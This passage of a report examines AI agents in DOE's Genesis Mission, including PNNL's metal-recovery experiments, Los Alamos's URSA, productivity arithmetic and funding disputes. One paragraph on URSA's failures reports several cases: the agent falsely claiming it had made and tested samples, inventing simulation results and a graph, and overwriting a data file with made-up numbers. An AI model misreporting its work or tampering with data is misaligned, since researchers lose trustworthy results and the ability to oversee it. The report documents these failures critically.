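The agent chose to recover magnesium from the well water, where it was less valuable than copper but far more abundant. It proposed adding sodium hydroxide, and one round of experiments recovered 86% of the magnesium as a solid that was 99.4% pure. When the researchers repeated the process at about a thousand times the volume, the solid was 98.7% pure.

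The work on samarium-cobalt magnets took two rounds of experiments. Samarium made up 21.9% of the metal in the starting solution and 85% of the metal in the best solid from the first round. An optimisation program then helped choose the experiments for the second round, which produced high-purity solids far more consistently.

For the neodymium magnets, the agent proposed two methods and tested both. Sodium oxalate recovered 93% of the neodymium and praseodymium at over 99% purity, whereas sodium hydroxide either recovered little or also precipitated a lot of iron. The researchers then asked the agent to separate neodymium from praseodymium, which are chemically very similar. The conditions that separated them best raised the ratio of one to the other by only 35% and recovered much less material.

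People carried plates between machines and corrected some of the agent's mistakes, including a wrong maximum concentration for sodium oxalate and robot instructions that omitted a waste bin. They had also told the agent to use simple, cheap chemicals and suggested precipitation as the method. Ritchhart and colleagues were looking for practical recipes rather than new chemistry, and other researchers had already reported the carbonate method the agent chose for samarium.

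The Department of Energy presents this work as part of the Genesis Mission and says it can shorten the search for separation methods "from months or years to days". PNNL paid for the experiments with internal research funds. Ritchhart and colleagues report about three days of nearly autonomous work but did not time chemists on the same problem, so the claimed speed-up is less well supported than the measured purities and yields.

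### URSA at Los Alamos

The Universal Research and Scientific Agent (URSA), from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, works entirely on computers. *URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) describes separate agents that plan a project, search the web, and write and run code. To form a hypothesis, one language model proposes an answer, a second criticises it and a third plays the part of a competitor. The first then revises its proposal.

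In the main test, URSA designed a fuel capsule for a fusion experiment in which lasers crush the capsule until its fuel releases neutrons. It chose the thickness of five layers, ran a simulation and used the result to choose the next design. It found designs with close to the highest possible neutron yield in fewer than ten simulations. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose the next design, needed at least 47 to do as well. But URSA had a published paper on capsule design to work from, while Bayesian optimisation began with random designs. Nobody built the capsules, and the simulation was one-dimensional, so it could not show whether a capsule would collapse unevenly.

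Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations*, tested a newer URSA agent on the properties of aluminium. Its values for the spacing of the atoms and the energy that binds them matched those from an established software toolkit. For the melting point, it gave 868 kelvin with a margin of error of 5 kelvin, while the toolkit gave 934. After the researchers described the method to use, the agent gave about 948 kelvin, which agrees with the toolkit's value within the margin of error. A user without a reference value might have accepted the first answer, because its small margin of error did not show that the method was wrong.

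Some of URSA's failures were more serious. When Grosskopf and colleagues asked it to find metal alloys for use at low temperatures, it claimed to have made and tested samples, and it kept doing so after they repeatedly told it that it could not do physical experiments. When a fault stopped it from running the fusion simulation, it invented results and a plausible graph. In another test it replaced a data file with made-up numbers, and the researchers recovered the original only because they had a backup. They recommend keeping a log of actions that does not depend on the language model, since the model's summary may describe work that never happened.

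The Department of Energy writes that scientists have already used URSA for "materials discovery" and capsule design, and that the Platform now includes a version of it. The materials work in these two papers is limited to known properties of aluminium and the failed search for alloys. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026) more cautiously calls the results "early demonstrations" and lists made-up results among the problems still to solve.

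### Which decisions the agents made

GPT-5 and SciLink chose physical experiments within limits that people had set, while URSA chose only simulations. The Co-Scientist interpreted an experiment that biologists had designed. PNNL has not yet reported an agent choosing or interpreting experiments on AMP2.

SciLink provides the clearest cases of a laboratory testing an agent's hypothesis, because each of its separation methods could have failed and one largely did. GPT-5 proposed reagents that ended up in the best mixtures, but Smith and colleagues say its explanations of why they work still need testing. Watering the plants partly tested the Co-Scientist's idea about the watering fault, but the technicians left none dry for comparison. URSA's capsule designs have been tested only in simulation. People set the overall goal in all four cases, and only SciLink had much influence on what to pursue,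 when it chose which metals to recover.

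## How far research can and should be automated

### Can automation double productivity?

To double its output in ten years, American research would have to become about 7.2% more productive every year. Faster machines can help only with the steps they take over. Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a computer program gains when only part of it runs faster, and the same formula works for a research project:

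total speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that machines take over, and s is how many times faster they do that work.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and machines can do 40 days of that work 100 times faster. Then p is 0.4 and s is 100. The 40 days shrink to less than ten hours, but the other 60 days remain, so the project takes 60.4 days and the speed-up is about 1.66. Even infinitely fast machines would raise it only to 1.67. To double output, machines would have to take over work that originally filled at least half of the project's time, however fast they were.

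In the plant trial at Oak Ridge, p was much smaller. If the plants grew for 40 days and a scientist then analysed images for two hours a day over six days, the project took 46 days. Making the analysis 600 times faster cuts the project to about 40 days, a speed-up of about 1.15 times. It also cuts the scientist's 12 hours of analysis to about a minute, so output per scientist may rise by more than 15%.

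Some of the slowest steps in research happen outside the laboratory. In February 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) invited more than 400 people from universities and science philanthropies to a summit on the Genesis Mission. Its *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) reports participants' complaint that a research team can wait one to two years for funding. Participants also expected human judgement and the time that physical experiments take to limit research even if AI worked perfectly. DOE staff used AI tools to help condense the notes from the discussion tables, so the document gives a range of opinions rather than a vote.

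Automation can also create work. In the 100-day illustration, if checking the machines' results took ten extra days, the project would take 70.4 days and the speed-up would fall to 1.42.

The best objection to this arithmetic is that scientists may not keep doing the same projects. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that people lose interest in an idea if they must wait three months for an answer, and that they ask different questions when answers come quickly. Better questions could matter more than speed. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley, complained to the magazine that "we fail 90 percent of the time". If two projects in ten succeeded instead of one, output would double even if no experiment ran faster.

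Ceder was describing his experience, not a measured effect, and the new questions may not be better ones. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a large study which found that researchers who used AI published more and received more citations, but that the scientific community as a whole came to study a narrower range of topics.

DOE has yet to explain how it will measure productivity. In Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), Darío Gil said that he wanted AI models built for science and faster, more useful solutions to the mission's challenges, but he gave no baseline figure for productivity. Participants at the summit rejected counts of papers and citations, and preferred to measure the impact of research on knowledge, technology and society. They estimated that a discovery takes about 20 years to have that impact, which is too long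 for judging a ten-year programme. DOE will therefore need earlier measures, such as progress on the challenges, which the participants suggested. Progress would be difficult to measure for autonomous laboratories, because their challenge has no numerical target.

### Can machines supply the ideas?

Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila, thinks a shortage of intelligence, not experiments, holds back most Nobel-worthy discoveries. He told Scientific American that most of the biology prizes went to people who connected separate areas of the field. On this view, running many more experiments might produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough. Beam has a commercial interest in the argument, since Lila is building AI for scientific reasoning. The company's claim that it developed an experimental cancer treatment for about 1% of what the leading effort cost comes from its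 own case study, and a low cost does not show that the idea was new.

Ross King, who works at Cambridge and at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has been automating science since the late 1990s. In 2009, his robot Adam formed hypotheses about yeast metabolism and confirmed them by experiment, and his team then checked the results by hand. In Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), King said that AI can generate ideas in constrained areas, often better than people can, but does not see the big picture. He added that most automated systems optimise something, such as a battery material, rather than test hypotheses. GPT-5's work on protein costs is also optimisation, whereas SciLink's separation methods come closer to hypotheses.

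King expects machines to eventually overtake human scientists. But he considers the laboratory more important than Beam does, because a brilliant idea is of little use if nobody can test it, and he thinks AI companies rely too heavily on simulation.

Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, doubts that current systems can make the largest conceptual leaps. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) proposes giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity. He argues that language models recombine what they have learned, while Einstein had to abandon accepted ideas about space and time. He also describes how an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to use there. Beam and Jeannot disagree partly about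 what counts as a new idea, since Beam would presumably call this result a breakthrough because it connected two separate fields, while Jeannot could still call it recombination.

Whether anyone can check the answer may matter more. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has found evidence of such a gap. According to Newsroom America (*MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks*, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful.

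Since King's interview in April 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, so doubts about their originality in that field now look weak. A computer can check a proof without a laboratory, and the result gives developers a clear signal for training.

A materials scientist or biologist has to wait for an experiment and may then disagree with colleagues about what it showed, as happened with the A-Lab. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that AI agents have designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bound to variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, but people chose the problem and ran the experiments. As of July 2026, the roadmap's contributors knew of no system that had discovered something new and confirmed it experimentally without human help. They add that laboratory hardware has improved more slowly than software. An agent may propose an experiment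 that its robots cannot perform, which limits open-ended research more than it limits fine-tuning a recipe.

### What should people keep?

Jeannot compares the automation of science with the move from workshops to factories. A researcher traditionally follows a question from start to finish, as a craftsman makes a whole object, and learns judgement along the way. In an automated system, agents carry out the steps and the researcher supervises. Jeannot wants institutions to think through the drawbacks of automation before they depend on it, though he does not oppose it.

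Automation could weaken the training of scientists. If AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university may buy computing power and admit fewer students. Output would rise at first, but eventually too few people would know enough to notice when the machines were wrong, as chemists did with the A-Lab.

In Scientific American's *Darío Gil*, Gil advises young scientists to ignore predictions that expertise will become obsolete, because deep knowledge of a field gives direction and rigour to the tools. According to Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, the mission also aims to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI. Participants at DOE's summit wanted education to emphasise judgement over routine work. It is unclear how students would acquire that judgement without doing the routine work, and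 a course on using AI may not replace years of examining bad samples.

Jeannot also fears that scientists will no longer understand their results. Strong chess players trust a computer's move because the computer wins, even when they cannot explain it. Scientists might likewise end up with theories that predict experiments accurately but nobody understands, and would then struggle to tell where a theory stops working. How much this matters depends on the use. A company can benefit from a cheaper protein recipe without knowing why it works, but an engineer who relies on a new reactor material needs to know when it might fail. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want agents to explain why a result holds. These explanations also need testing, since a language model can write a convincing one for a wrong result.

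Errors may also become harder to catch. Scientists catch mistakes partly because people with different equipment and training check each other's work. Jeannot argues that this protection weakens when the agents that propose, analyse and validate an experiment all use the same underlying model. They may all miss the same errors, and developers may later train new models on the mistaken results. The A-Lab had a simpler version of this problem. Its 100 neural networks had all learned from the same simulated patterns, so agreement among them was weak evidence.

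Physical experiments offer a partial defence, because their results can contradict what the agents expected. This defence works only if someone interprets the measurements independently. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues therefore recommend checking any high-consequence action against measurements the agent does not control.

Universities will also find it harder to decide who deserves credit. A hiring committee can ask a candidate to explain how she reached a result, but Jeannot notes that the answer reveals less if an agent did most of the work. Summit participants complained that promotion rules already reward individual achievement over teamwork, and some suggested using AI to identify each person's contribution. Journals' disclosure rules have done little to stop people from hiding AI assistance, so the roadmap proposes that laboratory systems record it automatically. A provenance record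 could do this.

The record would not settle who is responsible if, for example, an agent at one university damages an instrument at a national laboratory. The university, the laboratory and the model's developer may each blame the others. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose matching an agent's freedom to the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and extending it only as evidence of reliability accumulates. An agent might choose the next furnace temperature by itself but need approval to handle a toxic gas. This is more useful than a general rule about keeping a human in the loop, because a person who must approve hundreds of harmless steps may stop reading the requests.

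### Who sets the agenda?

Jeannot thinks that unexpected discoveries happen because thousands of researchers follow their own curiosity. Nobody planned the discovery of penicillin, for example. He worries that a large national platform will make research outside its priorities slower and harder to fund, and he cites climate science as a subject the Genesis Mission leaves out. One of the mission's challenges does cover clouds and the water cycle, but its purpose is to predict water supplies for energy. DOE's budget request for 2027 supports Jeannot's concern. According to AIP, the request would end funding for research on atmospheric and environmental systems, except for modelling work that fits the administration's priorities. The modelling budget would fall by 76%, and the remaining work would focus on using AI and taking part in the mission.

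Governments have always directed research towards their own goals. Universities lead most of the projects DOE selected in July, but they chose their questions from a list DOE had written. Participants at the summit noted that many of the challenges suit large research facilities, while much university research takes place at a single bench. They also did not want industry alone to decide which research is valuable.

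DOE's source of outside scientific advice has also been unstable. In October, *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise* (Zhang, 2026) reported that scientists doubted the department's smaller advisory committee could plan the future of the physical sciences. By late November, the committee had returned to its earlier structure, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026*.

### Misuse of remote laboratories

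A remote laboratory gives legitimate scientists access to equipment they could not afford, but it may also help someone with harmful intentions. The concern is greatest in biology. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that capable AI and remotely operated laboratories together make sophisticated experiments easier for non-experts, and that current biosecurity policy does not address this combination. A person can design an experiment in one country and have robots carry it out in another. The roadmap describes most screening of requests for such experiments as voluntary. It reports a proposal for laboratories to verify their customers' identities and form a security consortium, as companies that make synthetic DNA have done.

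Trump's order requires Chris Wright to set strict procedures for vetting and authorising people who seek access to the mission's resources, including the Platform. It also requires security standards for outside collaborators who use the mission's data, models and computers. These rules matter more now that Michael Kratsios's office wants scientists to run the laboratories from anywhere in the country.

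Laboratories need to screen experiments as well as vet users, because an approved user may request something dangerous by mistake or have their account stolen. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues call for such screening within a year, along with audits and a reliable way for people to stop the machines. The order's rules would not automatically cover a private laboratory outside the mission. Ginkgo already accepts experiments from scientists around the world through its own cloud service.

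### What should the government build?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) supports the mission but thinks DOE is attempting too much. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal, whereas DOE has 26 challenges and a platform to build. IFP wants DOE to decide whether the platform or the challenges come first, and to choose fewer challenges, with outcomes that Congress can measure. It also found that the 21 priority areas in DOE's request for applications did not fully match the 26 challenges.

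A longer list has advantages, because nobody knows which fields will benefit most from AI and small projects across many fields are a cheap way to find out. IFP itself acknowledges that choosing fewer challenges would cause friction, because some national laboratories would gain more than others and members of Congress might oppose a programme that left out their states. DOE kept the broad approach when it selected its first 278 projects. The programme could still narrow after the nine-month Phase I awards if the department continues to fund only the most successful projects.

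IFP argues that DOE should identify where it can advance autonomous laboratories and where it should let companies lead. National laboratories pioneered the robotic study of materials, but start-ups such as Lila, Periodic Labs and Radical AI have since raised large sums for this work. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, Lila has raised about half a billion dollars, and Periodic raised $300 million in its first funding round. That round was larger than DOE's $293 million competition for all the civilian challenges.

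Companies have less reason than public laboratories to share what they learn. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that several of the best-funded firms have published little peer-reviewed evidence for their claims. A public laboratory can release the results of its failed experiments, as the A-Lab did with its powder reactions, and can work on subjects with few paying customers. IFP sees PNNL's laboratory for microbes that live without oxygen as a sign that DOE is already looking for new areas to automate. The case for public money seems strongest for subjects with few paying customers and for shared standards that would let one laboratory's software run another's machines, and weaker for another general-purpose materials laboratory.

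### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

According to IFP, the mission's early funding includes money for work that the Office of Science already supported and money that national laboratories set aside for their own research. Other scientists lost little if DOE gave the Genesis name to AI projects it would have funded anyway, but they lost a good deal if it cut ordinary grants to pay for new AI projects.

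Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* makes the second claim. The company, which sells grant-writing software, puts the diverted share at 10% and says funding to renew nuclear physics grants is one-third short. These figures are weak evidence, because the company's posts describe the shortfall inconsistently and no DOE document confirms either number. In an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. DOE could settle the dispute by publishing the number and value of new and renewed grants in each research programme before and after the mission began.

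For 2027, the Department of Energy requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, about $1.1 billion (13%) less than in 2026, and named AI as a primary focus. AIP reports that the proposed cuts were smaller for advanced computing research (1%) and fusion (6%). The White House also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Joe Biden, told Liu that he welcomed the Genesis awards but that they could not replace the foundation's work, which helped to create modern AI.

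These are requests, and the House bill would give the Office of Science more than it received in 2026, so they do not show that DOE has already taken money from other scientists. But they make Gil's task harder, because researchers who expect to lose their grants have little reason to believe the mission will add to their work.
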